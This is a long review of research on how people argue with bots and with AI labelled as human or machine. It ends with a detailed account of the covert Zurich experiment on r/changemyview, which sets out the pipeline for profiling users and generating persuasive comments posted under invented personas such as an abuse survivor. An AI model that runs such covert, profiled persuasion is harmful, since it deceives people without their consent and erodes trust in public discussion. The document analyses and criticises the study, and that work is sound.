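People may resent being corrected on facts more than being rebuked for rudeness. Someone who shares a false story may believe it, so a correction implies that he is a fool, whereas a rebuke for using a slur against a stranger only reminds the person that many people condemn it. I find this plausible, but none of these experiments randomly assigned some people to a correction and others to a rebuke.

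Researchers have tested the bot's apparent status and group more directly, and neither seems to explain the difference. The bots that corrected false news also looked like white men and had about twice as many followers as the bots that worked best for Munger, but their corrections did not help. MIT News reports that the harm was slightly larger when the bot appeared to belong to the user's own party.

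Party does affect whether people block an account. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, had human-looking bots follow users without writing to them. In the first of two experiments, people were about 12 times as likely to block a bot from the other party as one from their own. In the second, they were about four times as likely to block a bot from the other party as a neutral one. A bot from the other party may therefore lose many potential opponents before an argument starts. Mosleh (2025) reports that people were more likely to respond to a correction if the corrector had interacted with them before, while shared party alone made no detectable difference.

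Public embarrassment doesn't explain why some experiments worked and others backfired either, since Munger's successful rebukes were also public. To test its effect properly, researchers would have to send the same correction publicly to some people and privately to others. Passive exposure doesn't always backfire. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), researchers used adverts on X to show short videos to randomly chosen groups of users in Nigeria. These users posted less hate, and about three quarters of the effect remained after the adverts stopped.

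The topic may also matter. The two experiments with the worst results both dealt with party politics, where a contradiction can feel like an attack on one's own side. But those experiments also differed from the others in what the bots did and what the researchers measured, so it is unclear whether the topic affected the results.

The results may also be less contradictory than they look. The correction experiment examined people's retweets over one day, while Munger counted uses of a single slur over several weeks. The same person could retweet nastier posts on the day of a rebuke and still use the slur less often that month, and neither experiment would have detected both changes.

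Wording made little difference where researchers varied it. The three approaches on Reddit did about equally well, and so did the different appeals to consider a minority's perspective. With samples of this size, however, the researchers could easily have missed small differences. Everyone who tested wording also kept the messages civil, so these experiments can't show how people would have reacted to a bot as rude as MGonz.

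### The message and the machine

Most of these experiments worked only if people believed that a person had written to them. To make his bots convincing, Munger had them tweet about things like the strawberry season, and only three people accused them of being bots. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026), an experiment on Reddit, the researchers wrote more comments by hand from each account than the bot posted automatically. Recipients would have noticed no difference if a person had sent the same rebuke from the same account, so the experiments measure the effect of the message and provide almost no evidence about the effect of arguing with a machine.

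Two studies are partial exceptions. Bail and colleagues told participants that the account would retweet 24 messages a day, but other accounts had written everything it posted. Foote and colleagues openly invited people to talk to a chatbot. Their control group shows whether the invitation changed people's behaviour, but not whether a human would have done better than the chatbot.

The experiments also measure carry-over better than escalation, because a typical account sent one message and stopped, whereas MGonz answered everything. When 180 people responded to counterspeech with hostility, the researchers could count the responses, but they didn't test what would have happened if the account had kept arguing, which might infuriate people even if a single reply calms them.

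Because the experiments were secret, the researchers also couldn't ask people how they felt. Munger didn't seek consent or inform people afterwards, partly because that would have meant giving his personal details to known harassers. To isolate the effect of knowing that an account is a bot, researchers would need to send identical messages from accounts that differ only in whether they are labelled as bots, and then ask the recipients how angry they are.

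## What changes when people know or suspect they face a bot

Several teams have had the same language model talk to every participant, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was a person. This separates the effect of thinking one faces a machine from the effect of the message itself. Most of these studies used private chats and measured changes of opinion rather than anger, so their results cover only part of what happens in a public argument.

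People who argue with a bot may believe that it is human, as the vice president at Bolt Beranek and Newman did. Others know that it is a machine because they have seen a label or a researcher has told them. Still others suspect it without being sure, like the man from Drake University, who told MGonz that it sounded like a robot and went on arguing. People can also mistake a human opponent for a bot, and that person may take offence.

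### Why people argue less with a known machine

In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people talked with an AI instructed to change their minds. It presented itself to some as a person and to others as an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly and used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however". They also gave fewer reasons for their own position, and the AI persuaded them more.

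Tomaino and Jung attribute this to what people expect to gain from arguing. Changing somebody's mind is satisfying, but people thought the AI's position was more or less fixed, so they saw little point in trying. With each rebuttal, people also look for another reason to believe what they already believed, which strengthens the belief. Someone who doesn't argue therefore stays easier to persuade.

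The researchers tested this explanation by telling people that the AI could be persuaded, or by giving them the goal of persuading their partner. In both cases, people argued with the AI more and its advantage shrank. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a one-way message, the AI lost its advantage. This last result is evidence against the idea that the label simply made the arguments look more expert or objective, because that should have helped a one-way message too. Tomaino's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

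A separate experiment supports the result for one-way messages. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no source. The messages moved people's support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labeled as human-written moved support about one point more than those labeled as AI-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose policies that people seldom discuss and don't feel strongly about, so a label might matter more on subjects people already argue about.

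If people argue back less, an exchange has fewer chances to escalate. This fits the experiment by Tadić and colleagues, in which participants knew that the confrontational bot was a machine and reacted to it passively.

A bot label could especially shorten the longest quarrels. If knowing the account was a bot raised a stubborn person's chance of quitting at each turn from 1% to 10%, the average exchange in the earlier model would shrink from 198 messages to 18. These percentages are invented, and Tomaino and Jung studied how people argued rather than when they stopped.

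People who think a machine can't be persuaded may sometimes be wrong. They are right about a fixed script, which has no position to change. A language model may also keep its answer when challenged. MIT Sloan describes a study in which a language model defended its original answer more forcefully the more consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged it. But chatbots also have a reputation for agreeing with users too readily. If people come to expect bots to concede, they may start to think bots are worth arguing with, and the difference that Tomaino and Jung found could shrink.

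### Does the AI label make people easier to persuade?

Other experiments with conversations don't show the same advantage for the AI label. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when people thought it was human as when they thought it was an AI.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected the AI label to help but found the opposite. Their 554 participants had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Two groups then debated the theory for three rounds with the language model Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group chatted with the model about the fire department.

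The researchers told one of the debating groups that their partner was an AI, and the other that it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make the human identities believable, they delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. A second copy of the model rewrote the replies for both groups in a more human tone, so that the style would be the same under both labels.

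| Group | Average change in confidence | Share who stopped believing the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Control | +0.8 points | Under 1% |
| AI label | −7.1 points | 12% |
| Human label | −12.9 points | 18% |

The human label was therefore nearly twice as effective on the confidence scale, although the difference between 12% and 18% wasn't significant.

But for this comparison, the researchers excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, because those people doubted they were talking to a human. The researchers had no such reason to exclude people from the AI-label group. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but people who realize they are being deceived may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had stayed in the analysis and hadn't changed their minds, the average fall in the human-label group would have been about 8.8 points, not far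 from the AI-label group's 7.1. The exclusions could account for most of the difference.

The experiment compares people who believed their partner was human with people who knew it was an AI. It leaves out people who only suspected it was an AI, although suspicion is probably common in public arguments.

Ballot and colleagues also tested the idea that people argue back less with an AI. They asked participants whether they had looked for flaws in the replies or thought of ways they disagreed. The answers did not differ clearly between the labels, though participants reported slightly more counterarguing with the AI (p = 0.06). Tomaino and Jung, by contrast, examined what people wrote. Both results could be correct if people find just as many flaws in an AI's arguments but don't bother to write them down. In that case, silent objections would have to strengthen a person's opinion less than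 written ones do, which neither study tested.

People who knew from the label that they were talking to an AI felt slightly more strongly that it was trying to force an opinion on them and that its replies threatened their self-image. They also considered it less neutral. In a statistical analysis, this difference in perceived neutrality accounted for about 3.9 points of the 5.9-point difference between the labels. However, participants rated neutrality only after the debate, and someone who has just changed their mind may judge whoever persuaded them more favorably.

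Other work also suggests that neutrality matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who saw a language model as politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. But in experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, people were more open to hearing an opposing policy position if it came from an AI (Stanford University, 2025). These experiments don't directly contradict Ballot and colleagues, because people can be willing to hear a view without adopting it.

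The topic may explain part of the disagreement. Boissin and colleagues let people discuss any conspiracy theory, while Ballot and colleagues chose one that concerned their participants' own health, and people may trust a machine less on that topic. The date may also matter, because Ballot and colleagues suggest that bad experiences with chatbots and critical news coverage have made people more wary of AI. If so, the effect of an AI label depends on what people think of AI at the time, and a result from 2024 may no longer hold.

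People can become wary of a machine as soon as it disagrees with them. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults considered a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. They made a choice and then received an AI's reply that either supported or challenged their reasoning. Participants became more confident when the AI supported them. Those it challenged did not become significantly less confident, but they saw the AI as more machine-like and less able to understand emotions, and they were less interested in using AI for such conversations again.

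Participants discounted the AI when it disagreed with them, but Gadget's summary, that people turn against such chatbots, suggests more anger than the results show. The study had no group that heard the same disagreement from a person, and people may discount a friend who criticises their love life just as readily. The Michigan result concerns a single reply, whereas Tomaino and Jung studied conversations in which an AI had several chances to persuade.

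### Are people less angry at a machine?

The clearest comparison of anger at people and at computers comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept £2 out of £10, but people often reject such offers.

*I'm Worth More than That* reports an experiment in which 44 people rejected 55% of unfair offers and only 2% of fair ones. They reported more anger at unfair offers than at fair ones, and this difference was significantly larger when the offers came from a person than from a computer. They also tended to reject more of the unfair offers from people, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06) and was clear only for moderately unfair offers. A later paper, *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game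 as a measure of irritability*, cites earlier research in which people rejected significantly fewer unfair offers when they believed they were playing against a computer.

A lower rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean less anger, though, because rejecting an unfair offer costs a human proposer money, while a computer has nothing to lose. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) compared the ordinary game with a version in which the proposer kept their share even after a rejection. People rejected far fewer offers in that version. They evidently wanted their refusal to affect the other player, so a person may accept a computer's unfair offer and still be annoyed by it. The anger ratings in the first experiment are better evidence that people get less angry at computers.

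This resembles Tomaino and Jung's explanation. People see little point in arguing with a machine they can't persuade, and they have little reason to punish one that can't lose anything. In both cases they put less effort into the argument, though their feelings may or may not become less intense.

The same behaviour can also mean something different when it comes from a machine rather than a person. If the vice president had known that he was typing to a program, he would have concluded from its replies only that it didn't work very well, not that Bobrow was being rude. A bot that repeats "prove it to me" ten times may be annoying in the way a broken vending machine is, but it can't intend the phrase as an insult.

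A language-model agent fits this comparison less neatly. It responds to what a person has written, so its insults can touch on something the person is sensitive about, even if they know that no human wrote them. People can also blame the operator, who decided that the bot should argue with them. After the publicity about @arguetron, some of the people it had fooled turned on its operator, Sarah Nyberg. Knowing that an opponent is a bot may therefore redirect anger at the person behind it instead of removing it.

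### Insulting a known machine

People sometimes abuse a machine even when they know it is one, as some of MGonz's web visitors did. If their messages become more hostile, that is still escalation in the strict sense, even when no human is reading them.

As far as we know, a bot has no feelings to hurt, and arguing with one may let someone get rid of their anger without upsetting a neighbour. But the argument could also keep the person angry, or get them used to writing angrily to other people.

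Suppose Marta, a shopkeeper, knows that an account defending a street closure is a bot. She calls it a liar four times and closes the app. If she is then patient with her neighbours, the bot has been a harmless outlet. If she calls the next neighbour a liar too, her hostility has carried over. Her messages to the bot are identical in both cases, so a toxicity score for those messages can't distinguish one outcome from the other.

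An experiment could test whether arguing with a known bot gives people an outlet for their hostility or leads them to carry it over to other people. Researchers could annoy participants with a mildly unfair task, then randomly assign them to argue with a disclosed bot, chat with it about something neutral, or wait a few minutes. Everyone would then write a reply to a real person who disagreed with them. If those who had argued with the bot wrote the friendliest replies, that would support the outlet idea, whereas if they wrote the nastiest, that would suggest their hostility had carried over.

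Abusing a bot is more likely to cause harm in public. Other users may reward a clever insult with likes, which could encourage more insults. Some readers may also miss the bot's label and think Marta is attacking a person, particularly if someone shares a screenshot of her message without the profile. They may then attack her, which would turn the quarrel into one between people.

### How well can people tell?

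Many people in public arguments have no reliable label to identify bots, so they have to guess. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 900 participants to guess whether their opponent was a person or a bot after short online debates. The 600 debates covered 30 questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or the language model GPT-4, and the researchers randomly assigned the sides.

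The debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and lasted about ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. Some opponents, both human and AI, also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation to help them adapt their arguments.

GPT-4 did best when it had this information. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people (95% confidence interval: 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the change in probability is smaller. For example, if 30% of people who debate a human finish with a rating of at least 4 for the opponent's side, their odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a probability of 44%.

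Without the personal information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a person, and having it did not make human opponents significantly more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues first reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, but withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference is 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07), so the experiment can't establish how much of GPT-4's advantage came from the information.

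The debates also support the idea that arguing strengthens an opinion. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, reports that people who debated another person moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side. They moved towards the position they had just defended, even though it had been randomly assigned. Only GPT-4 with personal information moved people towards its side, by 0.14 points.

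After the debate, participants had to guess whether their opponent was a human or an AI. They identified GPT-4 correctly about three times out of four, but recognised human opponents only 52% of the time, no better than chance. The table converts these rates into numbers of people for the 750 participants in the analysis, and its first row is approximate.

| Actual opponent | Guessed AI | Guessed human |
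|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 225 | 75 |
| Human | 216 | 234 |

Nearly half of the people who thought they had debated an AI had debated a person. GPT-4 was probably easier to spot than many bots would be, because it was instructed to write only one or two sentences at a time and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. It also wrote in a more formal and analytical style. Newer models with better instructions should be harder to recognise, but this wouldn't stop people from mistaking each other for machines.

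People who believed they had debated an AI had 37.4% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent. This is consistent with Tomaino and Jung, but it concerns people's guesses rather than knowledge, and Salvi and colleagues warn that it is only a correlation. People may find it easier to give way when they think they aren't losing to a human. Or they may have heard unusually good arguments and concluded that an AI must have written them. Because participants guessed after the debate, the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The guesses don't explain GPT-4's success, though. When it had personal information about its opponents, its advantage was still 70.2% after the researchers adjusted for the guesses.

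These error rates would cause a lot of false suspicion in an ordinary debate, where most accounts are human. If 100 of 1,000 accounts were bots and people guessed as they did in the experiment, they would suspect 75 of the bots and 432 of the 900 humans, so about 85% of the suspects would be human. The few accusations against Munger's bots suggest that most people don't consider whether every account they meet is a bot. If they start to do so more often, they will wrongly suspect more humans.

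### What makes people suspicious

Reminding people about bots makes them wonder more about whether an account is one. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 964 people to each label 20 Twitter profiles as bot or human. Half were bot-like and half belonged to real users. Participants received no feedback.

Participants' average estimate of the share of social media accounts that are bots rose from 31.9% before the task to 37.8% after it. Their confidence in their ability to recognise bots fell from 4.8 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. They also thought that bots influenced other people more than themselves, and this gap widened slightly after the task. Someone who expects more bots, trusts their own judgement less and sees their opponents as the sort of people bots mislead could easily become suspicious.

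The higher estimate may be partly reasonable, although Yan and colleagues call it an amplified bias. Someone who expects about 32% bots and then sees a set in which half the profiles look like bots has some reason to raise their estimate, unless they know the researchers deliberately made half the set bots. The true share is also uncertain. The researchers compare people's answers with figures of 5% from Twitter, 9% to 15% from an academic estimate and up to 20% from Elon Musk, which don't all measure the same thing. The study also had no control group, so being asked the same questions twice could have changed some answers.

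The loss of confidence is easier to justify, since confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who were more confident before the task did slightly better, but their confidence explained only about 1% of the differences in accuracy. Confidence after the task had no significant relationship with accuracy, and people who had become more confident during the task tended to do worse. So in an argument, someone who insists they can always spot a bot deserves little extra trust.

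Disagreement can also influence whether people think they face a bot. Yan and colleagues, citing 2021 research by Wischnewski and others, note that people may dismiss accounts with opposing political views by calling them bots. Similarly, the Michigan study found that people rated an undisguised AI as more machine-like after it challenged them. Disagreement may also make a human stranger seem more mechanical, in which case people would be most likely to mistake someone for a bot when they are already arguing with that person.

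### "You're a bot"

Calling someone a bot can be a sincere guess or an insult. If Tomaino and Jung are right, a person who believes they face a bot should have less desire to argue with it. Someone who writes "you're a bot" and then posts six more rebuttals is probably unsure, or means that the other person has no thoughts of their own. The man from Drake seems to have meant this insult when he compared MGonz to a robot, although MGonz was a bot.

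Suppose a supporter of the street closure named Pavel has seen Marta mention the two bankrupt shops three times. He decides that she is a bot and says so under her latest post. This gives him an excuse not to answer her evidence, since he sees no need to argue with a script. For Marta, this is worse than an ordinary disagreement because she has explained what she is afraid of and a stranger has denied that she is a person who can feel fear.

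She also has no good way to prove him wrong. A bot could deny being a bot as easily as she can. She could post a photo of herself in her shop, but this would show an angry stranger where she works, and he might call the photo a fake. If she ignores him, readers may take her silence as a confession. She can't use Botometer to show she is human either, because it no longer scores current accounts.

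The accusation could push Marta towards hostility, both because it insults her and because Pavel has just treated her calm, patient answers as evidence against her. A furious, very specific reply may seem like the easiest proof that she is human, since fixed scripts such as @arguetron's stayed calm and repeated themselves. A language model can write such a reply too, but Marta may not think of this while she is angry.

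Other readers may join in. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubted headlines labeled this way, even when they were true or written by a human, because they assumed that AI had done all of the work. Falsely calling Marta a bot might damage her credibility in a similar way, though doubting a headline is less personal than doubting a person. If Pavel's friends believe him, they may also feel free to insult her because they think no one will be hurt. Marta's friends know that she is real and see several people abusing her. They may then accuse Pavel's friends of being an astroturf campaign, and by then neither side is discussing the street.

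This account is plausible but would be difficult to prove from existing arguments. People probably accuse someone of being a bot when a quarrel is already going badly, so a rise in hostility afterwards may have started earlier. Researchers could compare threads that were equally hostile up to the accusation, or stage discussions and randomly assign a volunteer either to accuse someone of being a bot or to tell them their argument is weak.

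Labels on real bots would help Marta only if people took the lack of a label as a sign that she was human. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, most participants who saw no label didn't make that inference. They all read the same kind of AI-written text, and 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

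## The covert AI experiment on Reddit and the anger when it was revealed

Many people who argue with a covert bot never find out, but in April 2025 the users of one Reddit forum did. Researchers from the University of Zurich had spent four months posting comments written by language models there to see whether the comments would change people's minds. Many users were furious about the deception. It is much harder to tell how people felt about the comments before they knew that language models had written them.

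### How the experiment worked

The forum, r/changemyview, had about 3.8 million users. People post an opinion that they accept may be flawed, and others argue against it. Every direct reply to the post must challenge at least part of the opinion. If a comment changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a delta (∆). In one discussion, someone argued that schools should pay more to teachers of subjects with a teacher shortage. A commenter asked why schools shouldn't pay all teachers more instead. The poster agreed and awarded a delta. The forum's rules require civility and ban undisclosed bots and AI-generated comments.

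The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract they wrote while the experiment was still running. They handled each new post in six steps:

1. A language model discarded the post if answering it required knowledge of anything after December 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions: generic, personalised or community-aligned.
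3. In the personalised condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. Language models wrote 16 possible replies. The generic and personalised replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
5. Another model compared the replies in pairs, in a knock-out tournament.
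6. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The researchers started with 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks, according to Ho's (2025) *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The other 13 posted about 10 to 15 comments a day. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments between November 2024 and March 2025.

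Some of these comments included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that posed as a man who had been sexually abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Others posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, a domestic violence shelter worker, and a trauma counsellor.

### Were the bots really six times as persuasive?

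The abstract reports that the bots earned deltas three to six times as often as people did.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

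Regular users here are people who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. Experts are regular users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The bots' accounts collected over 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation.

Profiling people seems to have added almost nothing. If the three groups were about the same size, the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% is two deltas. This is consistent with the corrected results of Salvi and colleagues, who couldn't establish that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

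The researchers assigned posts to the three conditions at random, so the comparison between conditions is fairly sound. The comparison with humans is much weaker, because the people in the baseline chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, and some will have written only a single line. Each bot comment was chosen from 16 drafts, and half of the bot comments in the archive released later were at least 226 words long. The abstract reports checks for the bots' reply speed and the posts' topic and readability, but not for comment length.

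The baseline also depends on how many people reply. If 40 people answer a post and its author gives one delta, the success rate is 2.5%, however good the best few replies were. The percentiles partly address this by leaving out people who rarely comment, but a regular user may still write a long argument one day and a quick remark the next. A fairer test would have randomly assigned some posts to skilled human commenters with plenty of time.

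Deleted posts may also have inflated the bots' measured success rate. The bots had commented on 1,061 posts when the researchers wrote the abstract, but the analysis excluded every post that was later deleted, leaving 478. Those 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the 583 deleted posts had produced none, the success rate would have been about 6.6%, still more than twice the baseline. The Decoder's totals give a similar rate of 7.7% (137 deltas for 1,783 comments). Deletions could therefore account for much of the bots' advantage, but probably not all of it.

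A delta is also weak evidence that someone's opinion has changed. The poster awards it in public, on a forum that exists to encourage concessions, and it may concern only one detail. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they believed. People who post there have also invited others to change their minds, so the results may not apply to someone defending a firm position on Twitter.

The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that comparing the bots with human commenters assumes no other commenter was using AI. If some were, and AI does write more persuasive comments, the human baseline is too high and the bots' advantage over unaided people was even larger. It would be a more serious problem if some of the posters were bots, because a delta awarded by a bot is not evidence about human opinion.

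Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because the researchers never published a full paper. In laboratory studies, AI has been among the more persuasive debaters, so it is believable that it was more persuasive here too. But the claim of "three to six times" isn't reliable enough to repeat without these qualifications.

### How people answered the bots before they knew

Nobody seems to have measured how friendly or hostile people's replies to the bots were. The abstract gives deltas and karma, neither of which measures anger. The karma averages about nine points per post the bots had commented on by then, which suggests that readers generally liked the comments. But a few popular comments could account for most of the karma, and other readers' votes don't show how the poster felt about being contradicted.

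The deleted posts may matter even more for studying escalation than for studying persuasion. People upset by a discussion may delete the post that started it, so the missing discussions could include the most hostile ones.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the best later study of the experiment, looks only at the bots' side. It analysed 1,532 of the bots' comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. A language model labelled 93.3% of them as containing disagreement, correction or a challenge to the person's assumptions, and 72.6% as containing some concession or agreement, so at least 66% must have had both labels. About three quarters cited outside sources such as studies or laws, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience.

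Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the bots were more adversarial than human commenters on the forum. The bots had a disagreement rate of 93.3%, while earlier research had found about as much agreement as disagreement in the human commenters' arguments. But the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post, so the bots' rate mostly shows that they followed that rule. The human figures also come from other studies, and Jaidka and Ahmed recommend comparing bots and humans within the same threads.

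Some of the comments were blunt, but disagreement isn't hostility. One comment described a proposal to end people's right to vote at 50 as "ridiculously ageist". Others began by telling the poster what "your argument" had overlooked. In the Wikipedia study, openings with "you" were associated with later personal attacks, but people who post on r/changemyview have asked for objections and may take them better.

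Quarrels also seem to have had little chance to develop, because the bots almost never commented twice in the same thread. The archive's 1,532 comments come from 1,515 threads. The archive has about 250 fewer comments than The Decoder's total, and some of the missing ones may be follow-ups, but a typical bot still commented only once in a thread.

Researchers could still answer the question by comparing what a poster wrote back to the bot with what the same poster wrote to human commenters under the same post. This would control for the topic and the poster's usual temper, but not for differences between the bot's comments and the human ones.

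According to the abstract, users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but this doesn't show that they couldn't tell. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people usually recognised GPT-4, but the researchers had asked them to guess. On a forum where bots are against the rules, most people probably never considered whether a comment came from one. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet, since it is rude to accuse a real person of being a bot.

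### How the forum found out

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They revealed who they were and asked to tell the users what had happened. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by the negative reaction. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, and the researchers refused. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators announced the experiment to the forum themselves on 26 April.

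Users called the experiment "violating", "shameful" and "infuriating", and the announcement drew about 1,500 comments. Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and wrote that the company was preparing formal legal demands. One of the researchers told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

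Journalists quoted the angriest comments, and nobody measured how angry the average user was. Most people who objected had probably never argued with one of the bots, because 1,783 comments could directly reach only a tiny fraction of the forum's 3.8 million users. They were angry on behalf of the forum. The announcement also let them see one another's anger, which may have made them more punitive.

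This anger came from learning about the experiment, not from escalation within an exchange or the lingering effect of a bad-tempered one. Someone could have had a pleasant discussion with a bot in January, thanked it with a delta, and become furious in April without reading another word from it. A toxicity score for the January messages would not have predicted that anger. Like the people @arguetron had fooled, users were angry at the operators rather than the software.

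Several scholars compared the case with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook secretly changed the mix of positive and negative posts in people's feeds for a week and found a small effect on what they posted. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Atlantic that people were upset about that too, but that the Reddit experiment "felt a lot more personal." That makes sense, because the Zurich accounts addressed people individually and pretended to confide in them, while Facebook rearranged posts by real friends.

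### What people objected to

The most basic complaint was that people had become research subjects without their consent. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he felt violated. He had left most other social media because it was toxic and had come to think of r/changemyview as a safe place to exchange ideas.

The false identities made this worse. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argues that the invented trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, since people don't share traumatic experiences in everyday life. A real survivor of abuse might have confided in an account that posed as another survivor, though nobody knows whether that happened.

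Some people asked why the source should matter. One reader commented under Retraction Watch's article *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that the effect came from the words, and that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. Another wrote that their willingness to change their mind depended on feeling that they were talking to a person.

Both have a point, because a comment can contain an argument, testimony or both. Suppose Marta, the shopkeeper, posts that closing her street to cars will ruin her. If an account replies that her figures leave out customers who arrive by bus, she can check this herself, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. If the account claims to own a bakery on a closed street where sales have doubled, that is evidence only if the bakery exists. Nearly two thirds of the released comments appealed to personal experience, so many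 of them relied on experiences the AI had invented.

The profiling drew separate objections. A model had searched people's old posts to guess their ethnicity and politics, and Zurich's data protection commissioner said media reports pointed to possible violations of the law, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The moderators complained that the researchers had added personalisation without a new ethics review, The Decoder reports.

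It is unclear how much the bots used these profiles. Jaidka and Ahmed found references to identity in 46.1% of the comments, but their examples include "teenagers" and "American tourists", which may have been the subject of the discussion. The archive also doesn't show which comments the researchers had personalised.

The last concern was damage to the forum. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Changing your mind in public takes some trust in the person persuading you, so a user who gave a delta to an invented counsellor may hesitate to give one to a real counsellor.

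### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that the experiment had to be secret. People who know they are in a study may behave differently, and paid volunteers in a laboratory don't argue as they would on a forum. Real manipulators wouldn't announce themselves, so the researchers wanted to see how unsuspecting people respond. They considered the question important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

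This is a serious argument about method, but secrecy about a bot doesn't always require unwitting subjects. Researchers can recruit people who agree to join a study without learning exactly what it tests. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports an experiment with 3,160 participants. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy, and their views hardly changed. Researchers can also learn from disclosed bots. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that their bot broadened the range of arguments even when it was labelled as AI. But neither study reproduces a live argument with a supposed stranger, so the Zurich team was right that something would be lost.

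The moderators suggested an alternative that OpenAI had used, which was to test how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. Such a test avoids deceiving the original posters, but it can't show whether they would have changed their minds.

The researchers also pointed out that users of r/changemyview ask for arguments against their own views, and that 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day. The first point reasonably answers objections to the persuasion itself, but the second doesn't address what upset people, because a false story about sexual abuse can hurt someone who believes it no matter how many honest comments surround it.

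The researchers added that one of them had checked every comment before it was posted and that none advocated a harmful position. But this means a person read and approved the invented stories of abuse. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, the instructions also told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the university told Ho that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee could only make recommendations, and the researchers didn't follow the one about the rules.

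### What happened afterwards

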